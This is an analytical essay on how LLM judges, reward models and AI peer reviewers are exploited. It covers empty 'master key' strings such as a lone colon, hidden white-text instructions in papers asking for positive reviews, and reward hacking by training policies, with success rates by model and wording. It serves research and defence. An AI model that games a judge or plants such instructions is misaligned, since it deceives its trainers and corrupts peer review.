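# How superficial cues exploit AI reviewers and reward models, and what this means for philosophical writing

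## What are AI reviewers and reward models, and what counts as exploiting one?

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades or ranks text. Developers and researchers use model judges to mark answers, compare chatbots, review research papers and supply the reward that trains other language models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judges are much cheaper than human graders and often agree with them more than 80% of the time. It also reports that several well-known models sometimes accept a lone colon as the correct answer to a question.

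A judge can favor a text because of features unrelated to its quality. When a question has a known answer, someone can look it up and catch the mistake. Philosophical writing has no answer key, so a judge could reward the wrong features for a long time before anyone noticed.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge as a function of two inputs, the text to assess and a context that holds the instructions, the grading criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. The judge can assess one text in absolute terms, choose between two, or rank several. Its output can be a score, a label or a written rationale. Both inputs usually reach the model as one stretch of text, so the words of the person being assessed arrive through the same channel as the criteria.

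### Three jobs

The narrowest job is to check a response against a known correct answer, called the reference answer. In the set-up that Zhao and colleagues study, the judge sees the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. A simple program can do some of this checking. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule could compare it with the correct one, and ran the model's code against test cases. Such rules don't work well for free-form answers. If the reference is "about half of the voters" and the response is "roughly 50% of the electorate", a string comparison will miss the match, but a language model will usually find it.

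Open-ended text has no reference answer to match, so judges often score it with a rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each question has its own list of weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge writes a short critique and returns True or False, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Suppose a medical question has two criteria, advising urgent care (weight 5) and naming a drug interaction (weight 3). A response that does only the first gets a reward of 5/8. Zhang and colleagues also tried ratings from 0 to 10 in place of True and False. The ratings separated more responses, and the models trained on them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the ratings were not consistently more accurate. This suggests that a judge can become more useful for training without becoming consistently more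 accurate.

Other judges don't use an itemised rubric. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give the whole response a score from 0 to 9 or pick the better of two responses. Some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others give the verdict immediately.

Neither team had an answer key to check its judges against. Zhang and colleagues instead took the majority vote of three stronger models as the truth, and Liu and colleagues used the verdicts of one model, gpt-oss-120b. So for open-ended text, researchers often check one model judge against another, and they will miss any mistake the two share.

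The third job is reviewing a paper. An AI reviewer reads the whole manuscript and writes a review with scores, which doesn't require a specially trained model. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told a general-purpose model to act as an expert reviewer and gave it the review form of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, followed by the text of a paper. The model scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). It also wrote a summary, comments on strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. Most current systems work in roughly this way.

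AI reviewers are already in use, with and without permission. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment so far, at the AAAI-26 conference, where every paper that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. King and Worthington (2026) put the number of these papers at 22,977 in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Of the respondents whose assigned policy forbade any use of language models, 22.5% admitted to using one.

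King and Worthington also argue that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Even if they are right, AI reviewers could still be open to exploits, because a reviewer can be excellent on ordinary submissions and easy to fool with one that somebody has tuned to score well with it.

### A number or a written verdict

A reward model is any model whose verdict serves as the reward when a developer trains another model. A judge that checks answers or scores essays becomes a reward model when a developer uses its verdicts this way. The literature uses these terms loosely, and Liu and colleagues write "LLM-judge" for both judges and reward models.

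The older kind of reward model outputs a single number. Developers build one by taking a trained language model, replacing the part that picks the next word with one that produces a score, and training it on pairs of responses until the preferred response in each pair gets the higher score (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *RRC*). DeepSeek-AI built its reward model for helpfulness this way from 66,000 pairs. The score comes without reasons, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists first among the design's drawbacks.

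The newer kind writes its judgment in words, but training still needs a number. A YES or NO is easy to convert. For preferences, a common method is to show the judge a response alongside a comparison response and use the probability it assigns to the first being better as the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that when the judge reasons in writing first, these probabilities often collapse and no longer reflect how much better one response is than the other. Their method has the judge compare the responses in a group with one another and counts each response's wins.

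The advantage of a written verdict is that a person can read it and object, but hardly anyone will do so in a large training run. DeepSeek-AI's run for its R1-Zero model scored 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all, though it used rules rather than an AI judge. Even when a judge writes down its reasons, the training algorithm receives only the score.

### The training loop

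The model in training is called the policy. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
2. The judge scores each response.
3. The algorithm works out the group's average score and how far each response lies above or below it.
4. It adjusts the policy so that the responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

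The changed policy then gets the next prompts. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate the expected score. GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the group's average score instead. Groups contain 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and eight in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) still describes GRPO as widely used, and mentions DAPO and Dr. GRPO as improved variants.

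Since only the comparison within the group counts, eight responses with identical scores give the policy nothing to learn from. If the judge rejects seven and accepts one, the policy moves towards that one, whatever it contains. No step in the loop checks why the judge accepted it, so training reinforces a colon accepted by mistake as strongly as a good proof.

### When a higher score is an exploit

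Li and colleagues offer a definition that carries over well to all three jobs. Let *x* be a text, *V*(*x*) its true quality and *f*(*x*) the score that the AI reviewer gives it. A useful reviewer is one whose *f* follows *V* closely. An exploit is a change from *x* to *x′* such that

*f*(*x′*) ≫ *f*(*x*) while |*V*(*x′*) − *V*(*x*)| ≤ ε.

A revision exploits an AI reviewer or reward model when it raises the score *f* substantially but changes the quality *V* by no more than a small tolerance ε. A revision that makes an argument clearer is not an exploit, because it raises *V* along with *f*. This is true even if the author revised only to get a better score.

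The difficult part is defining *V*. For a mathematics problem, *V* is whether the answer is right, and an experimenter can withhold the correct verdict from training and use it to see when the judge goes wrong. For papers, Li and colleagues use *V* for the consensus of expert and responsible human reviewers, and ε for the noise in their judgments. Philosophers disagree a lot about the merits of papers, so a realistic ε for philosophy would have to be large, and the larger it is, the harder it is to tell whether a revision improved the paper or only its score.

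The bound on *V* also applies in both directions because Li and colleagues expect human experts to keep reading papers alongside the AI, which means an author can't risk making the paper worse. No human experts read the responses of a policy in training alongside the judge. If the judge's score is the only reward, *V* can fall, and any sensible extension of the definition would count a worse response that scores higher as an exploit.

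An exploit shows that *f* changes in some direction in which *V* does not. The same AI reviewer might still rank ordinary papers quite sensibly, as long as nobody alters them in that direction. The definition therefore doesn't support the further inference by Li and colleagues that such a reviewer prioritizes stylistic features uncorrelated with merit.

### From bias to exploit

AI judges make many mistakes even when no one is trying to exploit them. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. These errors are serious for an editor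 who relies on the reviews, but they aren't exploitation, because no author had arranged to profit from them.

A bias is a consistent error in one direction. It becomes an exploit when something selects for the feature that triggers it. Suppose an AI reviewer adds half a point to any paper whose abstract contains the word "novel". If one paper in twenty has the word, the average score is off by 0.025 points, and an audit of average scores could easily miss it. Once researchers learn about the bonus and all start using the word, every score is half a point too high.

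Authors can do this selection themselves by trying drafts on a chatbot and keeping the one it rates highest. A search program can do it faster. Li and colleagues used one that generated rewordings of an abstract, kept the highest scorer and started again from there. Training does it without anyone intending it. If one response in a group of eight has a feature that happens to raise its score, and the other seven are equally good without it, that response scores above average, and the next group will probably contain a few more like it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that this loop can amplify even small systematic biases. The result is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining reward through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task better.

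Not every bias can be exploited. Some judges favour whichever response they see first, but a writer who doesn't control the order gains nothing from that. DeepSeek-AI dealt with this bias by shuffling the order and averaging four judgments. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found* that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They multiply the rate at which the policy produces the pattern by the rate at which the judge rewards it, and call the result the pattern's exposure. If the policy never writes some odd string, training can't reinforce it, even if the judge would accept it every time.

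To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having seen them exploited in large runs. It used them for general tasks, but in the last reinforcement-learning stage it confined the preference-based rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

### Three ways to alter a paragraph

Take a short piece of moral philosophy, written in answer to the question whether an obligation survives when a weightier one defeats it:

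> A surgeon promises to operate on Tuesday, then breaks that promise in order to save a stranger's life. She did the right thing, but she still owes her patient an apology. She would have nothing to apologise for if the promise had lapsed once a stranger's life was at stake. So an obligation can still bind when a weightier one overrides it.

The argument is decent but has a gap that a competent referee would ask about. Perhaps she owes the apology for the patient's wasted day and worry, and would owe it even if the promise no longer bound her at all.

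**An empty response** replaces the paragraph with a string that contains no answer, such as "Thought process:" or a single colon. Zhao and colleagues call such strings "master keys" because the same few fool many different judges on many different questions. Here *V* drops to zero, and any human reader would see it at once. The exploit can therefore only work where no human reads the output, as is normal during a training run.

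**A hidden instruction** is a sentence the author adds to the file to tell the model what verdict to return, hidden from human readers by, say, white type on a white page. The reviewing system of Li and colleagues, like earlier ones, first converts the PDF into plain text. This conversion generally discards colour, so the added sentence can reach the model looking like any other. This is a form of prompt injection, which means inserting commands into material that a model is supposed only to read. The paragraph's visible words stay the same, so *V* cannot have changed for someone reading the printed page.

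**A visible rewording** is open to every reader:

> We offer a novel argument that defeated obligations persist. Consider a surgeon who breaks a promise to operate on Tuesday in order to save a stranger's life. Although her choice is fully justified, she still owes her patient an apology. The view that weightier considerations extinguish a promise cannot account for this robust datum. It follows that an obligation retains its binding force even when a weightier one prevails.

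The new version has the same case, inference and hole as the original. It adds a statement of its contribution, presents an intuition as a datum, and turns what was only awkward for the rival view into something that view "cannot" explain. If a judge scores it well above the original, the wording caused the difference. Anyone who inspects the file can spot an empty response or a hidden instruction, but this paragraph looks like ordinary revision before submission. Some referees might prefer it for its signposting. Others would mark it down for claiming novelty for an argument that philosophers have known for decades. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on which referees are right about *V*.

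## Which meaningless responses do model judges accept as correct?

Meaningless responses are the easiest exploit to study because nobody can reasonably disagree about their quality. A judge's false positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. In 2025 tests, the rate for a single meaningless string ranged from zero to 95%, depending on the judge, the string and the question set.

### Phrases and constant answers in 2024

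The earlier studies tested judges without a reference answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. They had a small language model score summaries and dialogue replies from 1 to 5, and built the phrase by repeatedly adding the word that raised the average score most. On texts not used in the search, a four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies and from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries.

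The phrases also raised some larger judges' scores. They worked on nearly every judge that rated how well a reply continued a conversation, but less well on stronger judges that rated overall quality.

The phrases had much less effect when the small model had to choose between two texts. Its average probability of preferring the text with the phrase was between 51% and 57%, compared with 50% without it. Raina and colleagues suggest that an effective phrase is harder to find for comparisons because it has to work whatever the other text is.

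Judges can still fail badly when they compare answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model. The null model won 86.5% of these comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified real model had won 57.5%. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks.

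The winning text deliberately imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, including a fake question and fake answers, which GPT-4 mistook for the material it had to compare. Constant texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time.

### Ten empty responses

The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested had much more help, because each of them could see the correct answer. In the prompt for general-purpose judges, the response appeared under the heading "Solution Process", just before the reference answer. The instructions were to compare only the final answers, and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. If the reference answer was 432 and the response was a colon, rejecting the response required only a comparison of the two, with no mathematics.

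The team first noticed the problem when a model in training began to write almost nothing but phrases like "Thought process:". They then tested ten strings. Four were single characters (a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon). The other six were openings with nothing after them: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

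They submitted each string as the whole response to every question in five test sets. Three were mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 primary-school word problems), MATH (5,000 harder school problems) and AIME (933 problems from an American olympiad qualifier). The other two were a multi-subject set of 6,000 factual and commonsense questions, and 5,000 open-domain questions from NaturalReasoning. Each judge gave 182,520 verdicts in total, and every YES was wrong.

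The table gives the percentage of empty responses that each judge accepted. The last two columns cover all 50 combinations of string and test set. The bottom three judges are specialised verifiers that earlier projects trained to check answers.

| Judge | "Thought process:" on multi-subject questions | Blank space on MATH | Average of all 50 | Worst of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0 | 92.4 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
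| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 29.0 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5 | 57.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 17.3 | 66.8 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Omni-Judge | 54.1 | 49.4 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

(The number in a name such as LLaMA3-70B gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

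A single test can be very misleading about how easily a judge is fooled. Claude 4 accepted "Thought process:" on one multi-subject question in 200, but on MATH it accepted a blank space more than half the time. o1 accepted 17.6% of the empty responses on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics tests, and 0.4% on AIME. Claude 4 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME.

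The choice of string matters just as much. General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems but a full stop on only 1.3%. On AIME, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1%. I can't see any property of the strings that would have predicted these differences.

High accuracy on a standard test didn't rule out this weakness either. The two judges in the table that accepted the most empty responses, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were right 92.5% and 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges match responses to reference answers. Presumably hardly any of the responses in VerifyBench are blank.

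### Does the size of the judge matter?

Zhao and colleagues ran the ten strings on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, at 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the strings least often, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

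Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that models of different sizes judge responses differently. On their account, the smallest model matches strings literally, so it rejects anything that looks different from the reference answer. The next sizes detect rough similarity of meaning and output YES too readily. The middle sizes compare the response with the reference answer carefully. The largest tend to solve the problem themselves and check the reference answer against their own solution, ignoring the response. Only this last part of the hypothesis has been tested.

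The pattern of larger judges being easier to fool seems to hold only for one family of models under one prompt. LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B accepted similar shares of the empty responses, 76.9% and 80.6%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested some of the same Qwen2.5 models on 471 mathematics problems with another prompt and found nearly the reverse. The 7-billion-parameter model accepted meaningless symbols 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the 72-billion model. Larger models weren't always harder to fool in their tests, however, since the 32-billion model accepted 16.6% of responses that merely asserted their own correctness.

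### Reasoning first, and taking a vote

One obvious remedy is to have the judge reason in writing before it gives a verdict, and another is to take the majority of several verdicts. Zhao and colleagues tried both at once on four judges, with five verdicts per response, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Voting probably did little to help, because it removes occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more likely. If a judge accepts an empty response with probability 0.9 each time, and the five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it with probability 0.99.

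The results went in both directions. On the multi-subject questions, Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.0% to 34.6%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model and the subject. I think their figures for mathematics show something more specific. These are the average percentages accepted after reasoning and voting, with the rates for an immediate verdict in brackets:

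| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 96.7 (83.4) | 82.8 (87.7) | 57.4 (89.1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5 (87.6) | 81.0 (78.7) | 38.1 (54.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 (12.8) | 51.6 (22.1) | 4.2 (3.9) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77.9 (79.1) | 42.5 (85.6) | 7.9 (82.0) |

When the judges reason before giving a verdict, they all accept fewer empty responses as the problems get harder, and the large judges accept more than the small ones on every set. These acceptance rates roughly resemble the scores the models might get if they took the tests themselves. We would expect this pattern if a judge worked out the answer, found that it matched the reference, and said YES without looking at the response. The results therefore support the idea that judges solve the problem themselves, at least when prompted to reason.

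This explanation can't account for every error. Without reasoning, LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of empty responses on AIME. The problems are far too hard for it, and a one-word verdict leaves no room to work out a solution, so something else must cause those errors. A judge that can solve the problem also doesn't necessarily make the mistake. o1 reasons before it answers and is much better at mathematics than any of these four models, yet it accepted almost no meaningless responses on AIME.

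### Taking the question away

In their most informative test, Zhao and colleagues deleted the question from two judges' prompts, leaving only the response and the reference answer, so the judges couldn't solve the problem themselves. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting meaningless responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on all five sets, but it still accepted one of these responses on 22.2% of MATH problems.

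This is good evidence that the question helps cause the error, because almost nothing else in the prompt changed, but it's weaker evidence about how. The judge may be solving the problem, as Zhao and colleagues think. Or it may be crediting the response with the reference answer, because an empty response leaves a prompt that reads like a solved exercise, with a question, a heading and then the right answer. Deleting the question would break up that pattern too. Replacing the reference answer with a wrong one would help distinguish these explanations. The judge should then reject the response if it is solving the problem, but still accept it if it is mistaking the reference answer for part of the response.

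Deleting the question helped least on NaturalReasoning, the dataset closest to ordinary prose, where Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 50.1% of the empty responses, down from 62.3%. Zhao and colleagues recommend deleting the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because judging whether two free-form answers mean the same thing often requires the question.

Leaving out the question doesn't protect every judge under every prompt either. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without the question, using Huang and colleagues' prompt, which tells the judge to fail nonsensical answers. The model accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, also without the question, the same model never accepted that string on GSM8K. The problem sets differ, but the gap is so large that the wording of the prompt probably accounts for much of it.

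### Training a judge to check answers

Specialised training has helped some judges a lot and harmed others. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the most resistant verifiers were two xVerify models, which output only a verdict. Neither accepted more than 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of meaningless response. Huang and colleagues say this is because the models write no reasoning that a response could steer, and because training on right-or-wrong labels teaches them to ignore irrelevant features.

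I doubt that the first reason matters much by itself. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also had to output a bare YES or NO, and some still accepted most of the responses. The training is a more likely explanation. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded examples. It accepted 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% before the training. The grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts 66.8%. A judge can evidently learn from another model's grades without picking up this weakness, perhaps because most of the training responses were real attempts, which the larger model grades well.

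Training can also make a verifier accept more meaningless responses. After Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match, up from 49%. It also accepted 35.0% of responses that merely claimed authority ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct"), up from 21.7%.

### Newer judges

The rates from 2025 are for older models. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 all have successors, whose rates may differ.

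*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) showed that automated search can find many more strings that fool judges. It also tested Zhao and colleagues' ten strings on six general-purpose judges, including later models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 families. It counted a problem as a failure if any of the ten strings worked, which is a stricter standard than the averages above. At least one string worked on 83% of MATH problems for Qwen3-30B, 68% for Llama-3.3-70B and 61% for Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, the figure was above 92% for all six judges.

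The same tests did not reproduce some of the earlier results for specialised verifiers. Omni-Judge accepted a blank space on 49.4% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but here all ten strings together fooled it on only 0.01%. General-Verifier's acceptance rates also fell from high to almost zero. The two teams probably used different prompts or read the verdicts differently, which is another reason to treat each percentage as specific to the judge and set-up tested.

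For judges released in 2026, the best evidence comes from the audit by Lyu and colleagues, who tried 14 meaningless strings on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and always rejected the other 12 strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, but it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Both are open models of moderate size, so these results don't show how the strongest current judges would do. They do suggest that a newer judge can reject the well-known strings almost every time and still accept a different one on most problems, a failure that a test using only "Thought process:" would have missed.

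## Do instructions hidden in a paper sway an AI review?

Hidden instructions often sway AI reviews, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they raised some AI reviewers' average ratings to nearly 10 out of 10 and barely changed others'. Unlike a lone colon, a hidden instruction can go unnoticed in a real submission, and some authors have already tried using one.

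### How the instruction reaches the model

A hidden instruction works only if the software that opens the file passes the hidden words on and the model then acts on them.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether software that reads PDFs picks up hidden text. Programs that extract the text stored in a PDF kept the hidden words along with the visible ones, while programs that read an image of the page missed them, as a person would. ChatGPT's website passed the hidden words on to the model. Gemini's did not, apparently because it worked from images. A Gemini model that follows hidden instructions in an experiment might therefore never receive them when a reviewer uploads the same PDF to Gemini's website.

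Length limits can also remove the instruction. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) hid text in the conclusions of papers, but one of the reviewing systems it tested usually cut papers off before that point, so the study had to add the text directly to that system's input.

Once the hidden words reach the model, they are part of the same input as the reviewer's request. Developers mark where each part of that input begins and train models to give the user's request priority. But Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that models still can't reliably tell commands from the material they are supposed to judge. If a sentence in the manuscript says what the review should conclude, the model may treat it as part of the task.

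Keuper suspects that following instructions precisely makes models easier to manipulate. Three of the ten models in Keuper's tests hardly reacted to the added instruction, and the same three often ignored the review form. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers the form didn't allow. But GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, mostly resisted hidden instructions in 2026 tests, which counts against Keuper's suspicion as a general rule. Developers can apparently train a model to follow its user closely and still disregard most instructions it finds in a document.

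### A failed pilot and its successors

Collu and colleagues first tested an instruction to write a positive review with no negatives, of the kind found in real preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). They added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o to review each five times with it and five times without. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. Every review still listed weaknesses.

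The model had already praised both papers, so the instruction could raise their ratings only a little. But it didn't suppress the criticism, which suggests that its wording was weak.

For their main experiment, Collu and colleagues wrote their own instructions and hid them in 26 rejected ICLR papers. Some were meant to produce a favourable review. Others were meant to make the model refuse to review the paper, or leave a recognisable trace in the review so that the author could prove a machine had written it. The researchers requested reviews in four ways, based on a study of how scholars would phrase the request.

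These instructions generally worked on GPT-4o and o3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on whether the text was formatted to suit the model, although an author who didn't know which model the reviewer would use could combine several versions. When Collu and colleagues compared their instructions with ones from real preprints, the real ones had less effect or none. So the pilot failed at least partly because of its wording.

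Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, show most clearly how the effect of an instruction's wording varies by model. They chose 100 ICLR 2025 submissions at random and hid four instructions in them, all copied from real manuscripts. Five models reviewed each version three times. The table shows average ratings out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

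| Model | No instruction | Short command to be positive | Request to accept | Command and request combined | Detailed outline of the review | Best result of automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 | 10.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 | 9.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 | 8.83 |
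| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the combined instruction worked best on four of the models but raised GPT-5's average by only 0.20, while the detailed outline raised it by 1.24. Testing only the combined instruction would have made GPT-5 look almost immune. The short command, which is closest to the one in Collu and colleagues' pilot, made almost no difference to GPT-5 or Gemini-2.5-Pro.

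For the last column, a model read the review that an instruction had produced and rewrote the instruction to get a higher rating, up to three times. This brought the ratings from three of the five reviewers close to the maximum. On GPT-5, the rewritten instructions did no better than the best instruction copied from a real manuscript. However, the rewriting started from the short command and the combined instruction, the two that had worked worst on GPT-5, so a better starting point might have produced higher ratings.

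### Three studies of GPT-5-mini

The disagreement between studies is easiest to examine where they tested the same model. Three of them used GPT-5-mini and reported very different effects.

Keuper found the largest effect. Without an added instruction, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It recommended accepting all of them when Keuper added a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores, and none when the added sentence asked for low scores.

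Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (*When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, 2025) hid a generic command to be positive in 1,441 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5-mini's average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, from 6.86 to 7.21.

The third study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), was run by much the same team. They hid a short command in 898 papers and looked at those that a model had rated below 8 without it. With the command, GPT-5-mini gave a higher rating to between 10% and 20% of these papers, depending on the conference.

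The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Keuper counted any rating of 6 or more as an acceptance. Suppose GPT-5-mini had given a 5 to every paper it rejected, and the instruction only raised each of these to a 6. The acceptance rate would jump from 54% to 100%, but the average rating would rise by only 0.46 points. The real increase was probably larger, but when many papers are just below the cutoff, a modest rise in ratings can cause a large rise in the acceptance rate.

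The set-ups differed too. Keuper placed the sentence directly before the paper's text, outside the PDF, so it was prominent and couldn't get lost in conversion. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a sample paper for each possible rating and told it to award a rating only to papers better than that rating's sample. These comparisons may have limited how much a generic command could change the result.

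Zhu and colleagues got a much bigger effect when they asked for something specific. When instructed to award full marks, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, though it had never given one without that instruction. When instructed to list only one weakness, it also complied in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini followed the first instruction in about 57% of cases and the second in about 81%.

The generic command changed the ratings more than the text of the reviews. GPT-5-mini's reviews still contained the same kinds of praise and criticism in nearly the same proportions. An editor would therefore see the usual objections alongside a slightly higher rating.

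### Do newer models resist?

Some newer models resist hidden instructions, but not all do. Li, Xiong and colleagues gave twelve models the same papers and the same short hidden command. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of papers first rated below 8 that received 8 or more when the command was added.

| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
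| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 25.0 |

OpenAI's models became far more resistant to hidden instructions between 2024 and 2026, while Google's small models hardly changed. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is the newest model in the table and among the easiest to manipulate. This matters because a reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may well choose a model that is free and fast.

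Results can also depend heavily on the sample of papers. With GPT-4o-mini, the command promoted 91.9% of the lower-rated papers from ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. The model, command and rating scale were the same for both samples, and the gap has no obvious explanation.

Li, Xiong and colleagues then varied the command for Gemini-3-Flash. Its wording mattered most, but its position in the paper also mattered a lot. Position mattered much less in Zhu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini, changing the share of papers rated 8 by less than four percentage points. Repeating the command did not consistently make it more effective in either study.

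One of their conclusions seems too strong. They report that hidden commands soften the written criticism even when the rating hardly changes, because the number of negative cues fell in 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews. But any small change to a model's input can alter what it writes, so adding a harmless sentence would also lower the number in many reviews and raise it in many others. To measure the softening, they would need reviews of the same papers with a harmless sentence in place of the command. The same problem affects the small share of papers whose rating from GPT-5.4 rose.

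### Reviewers that praise everything

A hidden instruction to be positive can't do much for a paper that the AI reviewer would accept anyway. Six of Keuper's ten models accepted at least 85% of papers without an added instruction, while the human reviewers' ratings were positive only 43% of the time. One of the six, Mistral Medium, went from 99% to 100% when told to be positive, but this small change isn't evidence that it resists instructions, since it fell to 0% when told to be negative.

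Testing only rejected papers doesn't fully solve this. *Beyond Imitation* used rejected ICLR papers posted on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, and found that they already scored above the acceptance borderline. The paper suggests that authors revise after getting reviews and mostly post the papers they still think are strong. Collu and colleagues also took their papers from this pool, which may help explain the ratings of 8 in their pilot.

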